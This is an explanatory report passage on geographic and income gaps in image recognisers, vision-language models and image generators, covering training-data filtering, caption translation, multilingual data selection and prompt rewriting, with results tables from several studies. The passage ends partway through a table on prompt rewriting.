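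The commercial services that DeVries and colleagues tested are now more than seven years old, and recognisers have improved a lot since then. But *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) compared 98 models and found that better recognisers don't necessarily have smaller gaps. On Dollar Street, the accuracy gap between Europe and Africa was usually larger for models with higher ImageNet scores. Older ResNet models had an average gap of 14.5 points, compared with 17.0 for the best CLIP model. Accuracy was rising in both regions, but almost twice as fast in Europe.

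Some of that widening is to be expected, because a model that recognises very little anywhere can't have a large gap. Once a model gets nearly everything right in richer homes, most of the remaining room for improvement is in poorer ones. Results in *DINOv3* (2025), which describes a recent Meta model trained on images without captions, fit this. They compare three generations of Meta's models by income and region:

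| Model | Low income | High income | Gap | Africa | Europe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7 | 86.6 | 26.9 | 65.9 | 85.6 | 19.7 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4 | 90.5 | 23.1 | 74.0 | 89.7 | 15.7 |
| DINOv3 | 69.6 | 90.9 | 21.3 | 76.7 | 90.7 | 14.0 |

Both gaps have narrowed slowly. If the scores are percentages of photographs recognised, DINOv3 misses 30.4% of photographs from low-income homes and 9.1% of those from high-income homes. The low-income rate is more than three times the high-income rate, about the same ratio as for SEERv2.

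*SigLIP 2* (2025) reports very different accuracy for Google's model on two sets of photographs. The best version recognised 95.7% of GeoDE's objects, leaving little room for improvement on average. It scored 57.2% on Dollar Street, with a gap of 28.3 points between the best and worst income groups. Across all versions, that gap ranged from 28.1 to 33.3 points, and it was less than two points narrower than in the previous SigLIP models of the same size and resolution. The differences between GeoDE's regions also shrank little or not at all.

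The income gaps of 10 points in 2019 and 28 points in 2025 don't show that the gap has grown, because the two studies measured it differently. DeVries and colleagues let people accept any of five guesses, while SigLIP 2 had to choose from a fixed set of classes. The studies also used different income groups. Comparisons within each study are more reliable and suggest that a substantial gap remained in 2025.

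Many people now use multimodal models, which can answer questions about a picture in ordinary language. Some of these use a model like SigLIP to process the image, so they may have the same weaknesses. There are few published results by household income for the large commercial models, and the newer tests mostly cover culture instead of everyday objects.

*Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 did well on two such tests. It scored 74.7% on CVQA, a set of questions about pictures from many cultures, compared with 48.7% for the best model in the original study. On WorldCuisines, a test about food, it identified 92.7% of dishes and the country of 78.4%, compared with previous bests of 88.4% and 66.5%. These scores are averages over all countries, so they can hide a low score for any one country.

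Tests that separate results by place find differences. *IndicVisionBench* (2025) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 did well on pictures from most parts of India but consistently struggled with the culture of Odisha, an eastern state, whatever the language of the question. In *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, correctly answered 95.3% of picture questions about China and 67.4% of those about Algeria, though the test used AI-generated images rather than photographs.

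BLEnD-Vis also included text-only versions of its questions. On one set of these, the tested models averaged 66% accuracy for Britain and 44% for Ethiopia. Some of the gap in multimodal models must therefore come from missing information about a country rather than from poor image recognition. OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since these tests, and the gaps may now be smaller.

### Separating income from geography

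Dollar Street's African homes are mostly poorer than its European ones, so a gap in accuracy between the regions could be due to income. To separate the two, DeVries and colleagues repeated their analysis on the 2,221 photographs from India, the country with the most pictures. Accuracy still rose with income within India.

Gustafson and colleagues counted the photographs in each combination of region and income:

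| Region | Low income | Middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,141 | 1,443 | 280 |
| Asia | 1,362 | 8,673 | 1,424 |
| Americas | 339 | 2,093 | 1,223 |
| Europe | 0 | 1,443 | 1,455 |

More than half of the African photographs are from low-income homes, and none of the European ones are. A rough calculation from these counts and DINOv3's scores shows how much this could matter. Suppose that region made no difference, and that DINOv3 scored 69.6 on low-income photographs, 85.7 on middle-income ones and 90.9 on high-income ones everywhere. Its score for Africa would be:

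(2,141 × 69.6 + 1,443 × 85.7 + 280 × 90.9) / 3,864 = 77.2

The same calculation gives 88.3 for Europe, a gap of 11.1 points. The actual gap was 14.0, so the mix of incomes could account for about four-fifths of it.

If only region mattered, the low-income photographs would score 79.9 and the high-income ones 86.5, a gap of 6.6 points. The actual gap was 21.3 points, so region could account for less than a third of it. Income therefore seems to matter more than region on Dollar Street.

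The calculation assumes that DINOv3's test used roughly the same mix of photographs. That seems likely, because its scores by income and by region both give an overall average of about 84. A bigger weakness is that each half of the calculation attributes any effect shared by income and region to only one of them. Most of the low-income photographs are African, so the score of 69.6 may already include some effect of region. This version of Dollar Street has no photographs from poor European homes, which would help to separate the two effects.

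GeoDE's photographs aren't labelled by income, so they can't settle the question either. But income affects which new photographs are worth collecting. Pictures of well-equipped kitchens in Lagos would increase Nigeria's share of a dataset, but they might do little to improve a recogniser that fails on dark kitchens with charcoal stoves.

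## Training the same model on different data

The recognisers in these tests differ in size, design, length of training and the pictures they learned from, so a gap between two of them could have several causes. To rule out most causes other than the data, researchers train separate copies of one model design on different collections of image-caption pairs, showing each copy the same number of pairs. If the copies then differ by more than repeated runs on the same data do, the data must be the cause.

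When a model is trained on a fixed number of image-text pairs, pictures from new places have to replace other pictures. If the total is 10 billion, for example, including pairs in Hindi means including fewer in English.

### English captions or all captions

In *No Filter* (2024), Pouget, Beyer and colleagues tested whether to discard captions that aren't in English. They trained versions of SigLIP, Google's contrastive image-text model, on image-caption pairs from WebLI, a large collection Google gathered from the public web. Each version processed 10 billion pairs. The English model learned only from pairs with English captions, as CLIP did. The multilingual model learned from captions in all languages. The translated model used the same pictures as the multilingual one, but with every non-English caption translated into English by Google Translate. The researchers trained three copies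 of each model to see how much results vary by chance.

They tested the models on Dollar Street, GeoDE and two other sets of pictures from many countries. One has 1,542 photographs of 884 landmarks in 84 countries. The other is MaRVL, for which native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish chose the concepts and the pictures. The last two tests in the table are standard benchmarks with mostly Western pictures.

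| Accuracy | English | Multilingual | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street objects | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE objects | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Landmarks | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| MaRVL concepts | 68.3% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Finding the caption for a COCO picture | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |

The translated model beat the English one on the first four tests and lost on the last two, and all six differences were statistically significant. Some of the English model's landmark mistakes show what was missing from the English data. It labelled the Milad Tower in Iran as the CN Tower in Canada, and São Paulo's cathedral as the Notre-Dame Basilica in Montreal.

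The multilingual model's gains on everyday objects were much smaller, and no larger than the variation between runs. One likely reason is that the tests use English labels, which favors a model trained only on English text. The landmark set is also small, so the translated model's 5.6-point lead there amounts to about 87 photographs.

On Dollar Street, the translated model did better than the English one on photographs from Africa and South America and worse on those from Europe and North America. The performance gap between photographs from the richest and poorest homes shrank from 32.5 points to 27.4. On MaRVL, accuracy rose for Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin concepts but barely changed for Tamil and Swahili ones.

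Pouget and colleagues also tested whether the image embeddings contain information about where a picture comes from. They fitted a simple classifier to the embeddings of up to 25 photographs per country and used it to predict the country of new photographs. On GeoDE, the classifier was right 23.2% of the time with the English model's embeddings, 37.1% with the multilingual model's and 36.5% with the translated model's. Translation gave no advantage here because the test doesn't use text.

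These are the largest differences in the study, but their importance is less clear. A recogniser has to give a Nigerian stove and an Italian stove the same label, which it can do without identifying the country each is from. The classifier may also rely on clues such as the writing on a packet of soap.

Combining the two datasets can give developers some of the benefits of each. When Pouget and colleagues trained a model on translated worldwide data and then on English data for the last sixth of the run, it matched the English model on ImageNet (70.3%) and recognised 45.9% of landmarks. That is about two points better than the English model on landmarks, but the last stage of training removed more than half of the gain from the worldwide data. Mixing the two datasets equally throughout gave 69.7% on ImageNet and 48.3% on landmarks, which seems a better compromise, though it requires training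 a new model from scratch.

They argue that a model trained first on English data never fully catches up, even after further training on worldwide data. Their results on landmarks don't support this very well. A model trained on English data for the first two-thirds of its training and on translated data for the rest reached 49.2%, almost the same as the model trained on translated data throughout.

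### How a quality filter removes pictures

Even developers who keep every language usually filter their data, because many captions on the web have little to do with the picture. They normally score each image-caption pair with an existing contrastive image-text model, as was done for LAION and DataComp, and keep only the best-scoring pairs, for example the top 20%.

The scores depend on what the filtering model has learned. Suppose a photograph of a wooden house on the Bosphorus has the caption *yalı*, the Turkish word for a traditional waterside house. The word is rare in the training data of a model trained mostly on English, so the model's embedding for the caption is nearly arbitrary, and the pair might score 0.15. With the caption "wooden house by the water", the same photograph might score 0.30. If the cutoff is 0.25 (all three numbers are invented), the filter discards the Turkish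 caption and the photograph with it. A model trained on the remaining pairs will learn even less about such houses. If developers then use that model as a filter, the next dataset may also lose photographs of them.

In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) applied a public filtering model to 128 million unfiltered image-caption pairs from DataComp. The model had been trained on three collections that its makers considered high quality, including Conceptual Captions 12M. About 40 million of the 128 million captions were in English, as were 14.9 million of the 25.6 million captions in the top 20% of pairs. An English pair therefore had about a 37% chance of being kept, compared with about 12% for a non-English pair.

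The researchers then translated all the captions into English and ran the filter again. This time, most of the pairs it kept were originally non-English (14.6 million). It kept about 28% of the English pairs and 17% of the others. Only two-thirds of the pictures were in both selections, so the language of the captions had determined whether the filter kept millions of pictures.

### Translating before filtering

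Nguyen and colleagues trained a small CLIP model of the same design on each selection, with a budget of 128 million pairs, and tried several cutoffs. The table gives the best result for each kind of data. The GeoDE column shows accuracy in the region where the model did worst.

| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English captions only | 16.0 million | 28.3% | 66.6% | 32.7% |
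| Original captions, all languages | 25.6 million | 31.6% | 68.8% | 35.0% |
| Same pictures, captions translated afterwards | 25.6 million | 30.4% | 66.8% | 33.1% |
| Captions translated before filtering | 25.6 million | 32.9% | 70.9% | 35.9% |
| Original and translated selections together | 51.2 million | 33.6% | 72.5% | 36.1% |

Translating the captions before filtering helped because it changed which pictures passed the filter. Translating only the captions of pictures already selected (third row) made the model worse, probably because the translations contain errors. If the benefit came only from putting all the text into one language, this should have improved the model too.

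The captions also mattered. When the researchers kept the pictures from the fourth row but replaced their captions with ones written by an image-captioning model, ImageNet accuracy fell to 28.3% and worst-region accuracy on GeoDE fell to 69.6%. But the captioning model had been trained on few non-English examples, so it may simply have described unfamiliar pictures badly.

More non-English data raised ImageNet accuracy here but lowered it in Pouget and colleagues' experiments, probably because the supply of English data differed. The English-only model here was trained on 128 million samples drawn from 16 million English pairs, so each pair was used eight times, and new images probably help more than an eighth pass over old ones. WebLI is large enough that Pouget and colleagues' English model would have trained on far fewer repeats, so each non-English pair replaced an English one that was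 still useful.

The pattern across regions is harder to explain. Nguyen and colleagues compared models trained on the top 30% of pairs before and after translation. Accuracy on GeoDE rose by 4.2 points on average. Africa had the largest gain, at 5.5 points, and Europe the second largest. Africa gained the most even though African languages made up only a small part of the data. This may be because some African pictures had captions in French, Portuguese or Arabic. The model may also have improved in general and had the most room to improve on pictures from Africa.

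Translating the captions also introduces errors. To check the quality, the researchers translated 100,000 captions into English and back, then measured how similar the results were to the originals. The average similarity was 0.63, with 0.88 for Bengali and 0.23 for Latvian. The software misidentified the language of one Romanian advertisement, for a double bed in white and oak, as Catalan and translated it as "Bedroom floor Bastide L140K, married, white + stejar". The filter might keep this picture, but with a caption that no longer says it shows a bed.

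An accurate translation can also lose a distinction. "Waterside house" is a fair English translation of *yalı*, but a model trained only on the translated caption gets no wording that distinguishes a *yalı* from a boathouse in Maine. This may be why training on both the original and translated captions gave the best results.

### Why standard benchmarks reward filtering

Developers usually choose a filter by training a model on the filtered data and checking its benchmark scores. If most of the benchmark's pictures are Western, a filter that removes all non-Western pictures from the training data can look like an improvement. Suppose 90% of the test pictures are Western, and a filter raises accuracy by 1 point on those and lowers it by 5 points on the rest. The overall score rises by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 points, so the developers keep the filter. In general, a filter raises the overall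 score whenever w × g > (1 − w) × l, where w is the Western share of the test pictures, g is the gain on Western pictures and l is the loss on the others.

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, found this pattern in an experiment on filters at Google. They used CLIP to select 5 billion image-text pairs with English captions from a much larger collection, and took another 5 billion English pairs without CLIP filtering. They trained the same model on each set, for 30 billion pairs counting repeats.

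| Accuracy | Unfiltered English | CLIP-filtered English |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.7% | 76.1% |
| Finding the caption for a COCO picture | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| Dollar Street objects | 50.6% | 48.6% |
| Landmarks | 55.8% | 53.6% |
| Naming the country of a Dollar Street photograph | 27.5% | 17.2% |

The filter looks worth using if you read only the first two rows. Both sets had only English captions, so the losses can't come from discarding captions in other languages. CLIP must also give low scores to some English pairs that carry information about other places, perhaps because its training data had few similar pictures or few of the names in the captions.

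Filters differ in their effects. Wang and colleagues also trained their own filtering model on unfiltered web data. A model trained on the data it selected had the best result for Dollar Street objects, at 52.9%, but recognised only 29.8% of landmarks. Pouget and colleagues removed about 60% of the pairs with a filter trained on worldwide data. A model trained on the translated data still scored higher on Dollar Street than one trained on the English data, at 48.3% against 46.1%, so this kind of filter doesn't cancel the benefit of including other languages.

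### How captions differ between languages

Adding languages changes a model's training text as well as its pictures, because speakers of different languages may describe the same picture differently. *See It from My Perspective* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) cites psychological research in which people from Western cultures paid more attention to the central figure in an image, and people from East Asian cultures paid more attention to the surroundings. If captions follow the same pattern, an English caption for a street photograph might mention only the cyclist, while a Japanese one also mentions the shops and the rain. A model trained only on the English caption would be less likely to learn to represent the shops.

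According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary, *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* (2023) used captioning software on about 3,600 images and found that captions in several languages together covered more of the content than captions in one language. It concludes that captions originally written in a language sound more natural than translated ones and also differ in what they mention and how they express it. It therefore recommends training multilingual models on captions by native speakers where possible, instead of translating English ones.

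Web captions also differ between English and other languages. Nguyen and colleagues ran English and non-English captions through the same translation software and compared the results using MAUVE, a measure of how alike two collections of text are. Two random samples from the same group scored about 0.96, while the English and non-English groups scored 0.62 against each other. Translation errors alone are unlikely to explain the low score, because English captions scored 0.89 against English captions that had been through the translator.

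The captions in this comparison belong to different pictures, so the comparison doesn't show that speakers of different languages see things differently. From the picture alone, a classifier could tell whether the caption was in English with 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the difference in the text must therefore come from what people photograph and sell in each place.

Comparisons between languages can mislead even when the captions describe the same pictures. Crossmodal-3600 is a set of 3,600 photographs that native speakers captioned in 36 languages. Pouget and colleagues found that their English model matched a picture to its English caption 50.6% of the time, but to a caption translated from another language 62.7% of the time. On inspection, the non-English captions tended to be more detailed, which the researchers suspect reflects the particular people who wrote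 them rather than a cultural difference.

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) tested one of Nguyen and colleagues' models on kinds of reasoning that require information captions tend to leave out, such as what is absent from a picture. The model did worse than a similar one trained on LAION's English captions, and the study concludes that speakers of all languages omit this information. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, because the LAION model learned from a different and much larger collection.

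### Whether more data is enough

Without a filter, a larger collection contains more pictures from everywhere. To test whether this helps, Wang and colleagues gathered 100 billion pairs in all languages, then took random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion. Every model had a budget of 100 billion pairs, so it saw the largest set once, the middle one ten times and the smallest one a hundred times. These are the results for the largest of three model sizes:

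| Accuracy | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| Dollar Street objects | 51.4% | 52.6% |
| GeoDE objects | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Landmarks | 59.9% | 61.2% |
| Naming the country of a Dollar Street photograph | 40.9% | 46.3% |
| Naming the country of a GeoDE photograph | 49.8% | 52.4% |

Wang and colleagues report a statistically significant gain on tests of cultural diversity and none on Western benchmarks. But the largest gains came from naming the country, which was the task in half of their cultural tests. The effect on naming objects was small and inconsistent. The middle-sized model's accuracy on Dollar Street objects fell from 51.9% to 51.0%. The accuracy gap between the richest and poorest homes narrowed by about one point in two model sizes and widened by about half a point in the third.

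A random sample has the same mix of countries and languages as the whole, so the larger collection was no less skewed than the smaller ones, but it had more distinct examples. Telugu made up 0.036% of the data, which is 3.6 million pairs out of 10 billion and 36 million out of 100 billion. The extra examples can be enough for a model to learn a rare thing better. A country can also be badly under-represented in a very large dataset and still have more pictures than it would in a small, balanced one.

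Wang and colleagues also tested giving some languages a larger share of the data. Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Maori, Swahili and Telugu together made up 0.8%, compared with 35% for English. The researchers repeated existing pairs in these seven languages, without adding new pictures, until each language reached 1%. With the 100-billion-pair collection, the middle-sized model went from finding the right Filipino caption for 28.6% of pictures to 39.8%, but its score for Hindi stayed at about 36.5%. Its accuracy in naming the country of GeoDE photographs rose from 42.2% to 46.7%, while its accuracy on Dollar Street objects didn't improve.

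### Selecting data separately for each language

Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, avoided both the English-only rule and filtering by similarity score. Their method, developed at Meta, selects pairs by the words in the captions. It starts with a list of concepts for each language, taken from Wikipedia and from versions of WordNet, and keeps captions that contain at least one of them. It then thins out the common concepts so that "cat" doesn't crowd out "Taipei 101". A concept that appears in n captions has this chance of selecting each one:

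chance = 1 if n is below a threshold t, and t / n otherwise

In the earlier version of the method, the threshold t was 170,000 for English. If a concept had 1.7 million captions, each therefore had a 10% chance of being selected through that concept, while if it had 5,000, all were kept. The same threshold would be too high for a language with a tenth as much data, because the common concept would have only 170,000 captions and all of them would be kept. Chuang and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each language, so that rare concepts account for 6% of the matches in every language. In a test with a small model, replacing a single threshold with separate ones raised ImageNet accuracy from 61.1% to 64.7% but had much less effect on the multilingual tests.

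They then trained large models of the same design on either the full collection or only the English part, which was about 44% of it.

| Training data | Pairs seen | ImageNet | Dollar Street objects | GeoDE objects | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 billion | 80.4% | 37.2% | 93.4% | 52.8% |
| Worldwide | 13 billion | 79.5% | 37.2% | 94.3% | 65.8% |
| Worldwide | 29 billion | 81.3% | 37.9% | 93.4% | 69.0% |

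Only the models in the first two rows were trained on the same number of pairs. Between those two, worldwide data lowered the ImageNet score by about one point and raised the landmark score by 13 points. The model in the third row was trained on as many English pairs as the English model plus 16 billion others, 2.3 times as many pairs in total, and it scored higher than the English model on ImageNet. This suggests that the loss in the second row came from training on fewer English pairs, not from harm done by the other languages. A smaller model still lost 0.7 points on ImageNet when trained on the larger number of pairs, so Chuang and colleagues conclude that the model must also be big enough.

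*Meta CLIP 2* (2025), a summary by the same team at Meta FAIR, attributes the English model's landmark score to a strong Western bias and states that "worldwide data fixes this". That reasonably describes the landmark results, but accuracy on Dollar Street objects didn't change with an equal budget.

### Landmarks and household objects

The same contrast appears in most of the experiments. This table shows how many points accuracy changed when only the training data did:

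| Change in the data | Dollar Street objects | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| English to all languages (Pouget and colleagues) | +0.3 | +2.3 |
| English to all languages, translated (Pouget and colleagues) | +1.4 | +5.6 |
| English to worldwide (Chuang and colleagues) | 0.0 | +13.0 |
| 10 billion to 100 billion pairs (Wang and colleagues, largest model) | +1.2 | +1.3 |

Web data covers landmarks unusually well. A famous mosque has its own name, thousands of people photograph it, and many of them write the name in the caption, often in the local language. Adding data in that language therefore supplies captioned photographs the model lacks. But few people put a photograph of their charcoal stove online, and those who do may not call it a stove. If such pictures are scarce on the whole web, removing a language filter can't add many of them to the training data.

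This fits the finding that income seems to matter more than region on Dollar Street. The best evidence against it is that Pouget and colleagues measured a five-point reduction in the income gap. Part of that reduction may have come from lower accuracy on photographs from rich homes, since their translated model did worse on those from Europe and North America.

The evidence also depends heavily on a few test sets. All three groups used Dollar Street, GeoDE and the same collection of landmarks, so their results are not fully independent. None of these test sets covers weddings, clothes or festivals in depth, and captions in other languages might help most with those subjects.

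### The language model's part in the bias

A multimodal model combines an image model with a language model, which has usually learned from far more text than the image model has. Ananthram and colleagues tested whether the language model contributes to Western bias. They measured bias as a ratio:

bias = accuracy on Western examples / accuracy on East Asian examples

A score of 1 means equal accuracy, and a score of 2 means the model is right twice as often on Western examples. The researchers used three tasks: naming Dollar Street objects, answering multiple-choice questions about photographs, and choosing the emotion that a work of art evokes. English-speaking and Chinese-speaking annotators had labelled the works of art, and the right answer for each group was the one most of its annotators had chosen.

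Nearly all the existing models the researchers tested did better on Western examples in every task, and prompting in Chinese didn't consistently help. These models differed in many ways, so the researchers built their own. Each combined the same CLIP image model with one of two language models of the same size, both trained on about 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Llama 2, from Meta, was trained mainly on English, and Baichuan 2, from a Chinese company, on English and Chinese. The researchers also varied the prompt language and whether the captions used to connect the image and language models were in one language or both.

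The models built on Baichuan 2 were less biased, even when the researchers asked questions in English. Asking in Chinese also reduced the bias, and the reduction was much larger when the language model had learned from plenty of Chinese text. Using captions in both languages to connect the models' parts did not make up for a lack of this earlier training. The effects were stronger for questions about emotions in art, but they also appeared in questions with a single correct answer.

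Since the image model was the same throughout, differences in its training pictures can't explain these results. A language model trained on text about *youtiao*, a Chinese fried dough, may be able to name it from a picture that CLIP represents only as something long and golden. This agrees with the text-only results from BLEnD-Vis.

The experiment is less controlled than the ones on image data because the researchers didn't train the language models themselves. Meta and Baichuan used different texts and methods, so language is the most obvious difference between the two models but not the only one. The bias ratio can also fall without any improvement on East Asian examples. If accuracy drops from 60% to 50% on Western examples and stays at 40% on East Asian ones, the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.25. For the photograph questions, most of the Western examples came from a different test than the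 East Asian ones, so a single model's ratio partly reflects which test was harder. Comparing two models on the same questions avoids that problem.

*Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares English-only and multilingual training and finds that multilingual training generally improves accuracy in other languages without reducing it in English. The questions came from translations of existing benchmarks, including one on school science. A question about a diagram of the water cycle has the same answer in every language, so these scores show whether a model understands Italian or Hindi, but not whether it would recognise an Indian bridegroom.

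## Asking image generators in different languages

Unlike a recogniser, an image generator has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out. The prompt "a house" doesn't mention a roof, walls or a street, but the generator has to draw them, and they usually suggest a country.

Image generators may keep showing the same few places when a prompt names no country, and may reduce a country to a handful of clichés when the prompt does name it.

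### How a prompt becomes a picture

Many image generators, including Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to captioned pictures and teach the model to remove it, using the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the software turns the prompt into embeddings and starts from pure noise. The model then removes a little noise at a time, often over 30 to 50 steps, and each step brings the picture closer to fitting the prompt. Different starting noise gives a different picture, but the result also depends on which pictures accompanied the prompt's words in training.

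Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues explain in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) that in many commercial systems, a language model rewrites the prompt before the image model receives it, usually making it much longer. Users typically can't turn this off. The companies' websites don't show the rewritten prompt, though some companies return it to programmers who connect to the system directly.

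For example, when the researchers asked in Finnish for "a lawyer in Finland", OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 added snow-dusted buildings and a Finnish flag. DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI system, depicted "a person doing sports in Egypt" as a runner by the Nile with the pyramids in the background. It also put the Sydney Opera House and a koala in an image of an Australian opposition politician.

Rewriting also limits how much the prompt's language can affect the picture. DALL-E 3 and Google's Imagen 4 rewrote every prompt into English, while 52.6% of GPT-Image-1.5's rewritten prompts were in other languages. In the first two systems, a Hindi prompt can affect the picture only through its English rewrite.

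### When the prompt names no country

*Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* (Basu, Babu and Pruthi, 2023) was the first large survey of what generators show by default. In it, 540 people in 27 countries rated pictures of ten things, including houses, weddings and kitchens, made by DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. Each person scored 80 pictures from 1 to 5 for how well the pictures matched their own surroundings.

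When the prompt named no country, the average score was 2.39. Country averages were highest in the United States (3.35) and India (3.24) and lowest in Japan (1.95) and Greece (1.94). DALL-E 2's images of houses averaged 3.95 in the United States and Canada and 2.09 in the other countries.

Countries' scores had a correlation of 0.64 with population and almost none with income per person. India's high score also suggests that generators don't simply show rich countries. But the survey missed most poor countries. The researchers tried to reach people in 88 countries and got only two responses from Nigeria and three from Kenya.

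Those models are now old, but leaving the country out of a prompt still causes problems. *CultureScore* (2026) tested video generators, drawing on the judgements of 45 residents of nine countries, and found that prompts that didn't name a country gave the worst results throughout.

### Whether the prompt's language fills the gap

In web search, changing the language replaces nearly all the pictures. For image generators, the evidence is mixed on whether writing a prompt in Hindi, for example, is a good way to get Indian scenes.

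In the most recent test, *Whose Values Are Generated?*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave six image generators 960 neutral scenes, such as a teacher and students communicating in a classroom, without specifying whether the teacher lectures or listens. AI models then checked the images for visual evidence of six pairs of opposing values, such as hierarchy and equality. All six generators leaned the same way on every pair, for example towards equality and individual independence. Switching the prompts from English to Chinese reversed none of these tendencies. Setting the scene in China had more effect, but it mostly strengthened or weakened the tendencies rather than reversing them.

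The method's judgements matched those of human reviewers 84.2% of the time in a sample of 60 pictures. Still, inferring values from a picture is imprecise. For example, a teacher shown leaning towards a pupil may just be helping with a sum.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Where Culture Fades*, also found that prompts in other languages often produced culturally neutral or English-biased pictures. They concluded that the two models they examined had learned the relevant cultural knowledge but that the prompts activated it too weakly. Strengthening the neurons linked to that knowledge improved the results.

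Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, found the opposite problem. They wrote prompts such as "a photo of a German person" for 171 cultural identities, had native speakers translate them from English into 13 other languages, and ran them through seven models. For each picture, they calculated:

score = similarity to the average picture for the identity named − similarity to the average picture for the prompt's language

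Suppose a Japanese prompt asks for a German person, and the picture has a similarity of 0.70 to the average "German" picture and 0.75 to the average picture from Japanese prompts. Subtracting the second number from the first gives a score of −0.05, which means the prompt's language influenced the picture more than the requested nationality did. Six of the seven models had negative average scores, and all but one showed a strong bias towards the prompt language in at least two languages. Prompts in these languages often produced stereotyped pictures.

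Much of this disagreement may come from differences between the models. Four of the seven that Holtermann and colleagues tested were not advertised as multilingual. A model that handles Japanese poorly may still have learned to associate Japanese characters with pictures from Japan, so using the script works like naming the country. A system that first rewrites the prompt in English removes that clue. The studies also measured different things, and a picture can show a Japanese face without expressing any particular view of hierarchy.

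They also disagree about whether a prompt's language should affect the picture. Shi and colleagues want the picture to reflect the culture of the prompt's language, while Holtermann and colleagues expect prompts with the same meaning to give similar pictures. Japan is a reasonable guess for a Japanese prompt that names no country. A Spanish prompt is harder, because it could come from any of about 20 countries. When a prompt says "German", the language it is written in shouldn't override that.

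### What the rewriting step adds

Urman and colleagues wrote 280 English prompts about everyday life, 20 on each of 14 subjects, such as housing, holidays and policing. These prompts named no country and served as a baseline. The researchers then made versions for 31 language-country pairs in 15 languages by adding a country and translating the prompt where needed. Spanish, for example, was paired with both Mexico and Spain. Between January 2025 and April 2026, they sent all 8,960 prompts, 32 versions of each original, to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 and collected the rewritten text the models returned.

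Their first measure, contextual markedness, is how far the rewritten prompt moves when the original names a country:

markedness = 1 − cosine similarity between the rewritten prompt with a country and the rewritten prompt without one

The United States had the lowest average in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), so the text for "a living room" is most like the text for "a living room in the United States" before any image model is involved. The United Kingdom came second (0.24 to 0.35), while Finland, with prompts in Finnish, reached 0.47 in DALL-E 3. Translation could raise the averages for other languages, but it can't explain all the differences, because Germany came third even though its prompts were in German.

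High markedness isn't necessarily a fault, since living rooms do differ. The second measure, cultural flattening, is closer to what people mean by a cliché. Software lists the words that rewriting added for each country and finds the distinctive ones, which are common for that country and rare for the others. The score is the average of two shares:

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive. Spread is the share of prompts that gained at least one of the country's ten most distinctive words. With a prevalence of 18% and a spread of 90%, the score would be 0.54.

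Switzerland scored above 0.48 in all three of its languages, and Finland reached 0.55 with Swedish prompts in GPT-Image-1.5. In these countries, prevalence was only 15–22% but spread was 77–96%, with a few words such as "snow" and "chalet" turning up almost everywhere. Flattening therefore also affects rich Western countries, although the study's summary gives the impression that it is only a problem for poor or non-Western ones. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages.

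For the third measure, the researchers read the 20 most distinctive words for each pair and judged whether they matched common stereotypes. These are the top five for two pairs:

| Country and language | DALL-E 3 | GPT-Image-1.5 | Imagen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, Finnish | winter, snow, lake, northern, pine | nordic, snowy, winter, snow, pine | pine, nordic, snow, birch, lake |
| Egypt, Arabic | pyramid, palm, sphinx, desert, galabeya | pyramid, palm, arab, desert, mosque | pyramid, koshary, palm, feluccas, galabeyas |

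A galabeya is a long robe, koshary is a dish of rice, lentils and pasta, and a felucca is a sailing boat.

Any list of distinctive words will look like a list of clichés. DALL-E 3's list for the United States includes "eagle", "picket" and "baseball". The spread scores are better evidence than these lists because they measure how often such words appear when the prompt doesn't call for them. Finland's winter words appeared even for prompts about advertising and politics.

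The lists also suggest that the country's name matters much more than the language. Imagen 4's top four words for Switzerland were "alps", "chalet", "snow" and "alpine", in that order, whether the prompts were in French, German or Italian. When the prompts were in French but named France, the top four were "baguette", "boulangerie", "croissant" and "bistro".

### Whether rewriting changes the pictures

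An image model might add pyramids to pictures of Egypt even when the prompt hasn't been rewritten. To isolate the effect of rewriting, Urman and colleagues used two open models that have no rewriting step, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. They gave each model both the original prompts and GPT-Image-1.5's rewritten versions, and kept all other settings the same. Each model's own biases affect both sets of pictures, so a consistent difference between the sets must come from the rewriting.

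They used only English prompts about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, so that translation couldn't affect the results. Another AI model described the pictures, and the researchers counted how many descriptions contained each word. These are some of the results for Flux 2 Dev:

| Country | Word in the description | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | jack (as in Union Jack) | 11.7% | 39.8% |
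| United Kingdom | rain | 0% | 8.8% |
| Australia | desert | 0% | 14.3% |
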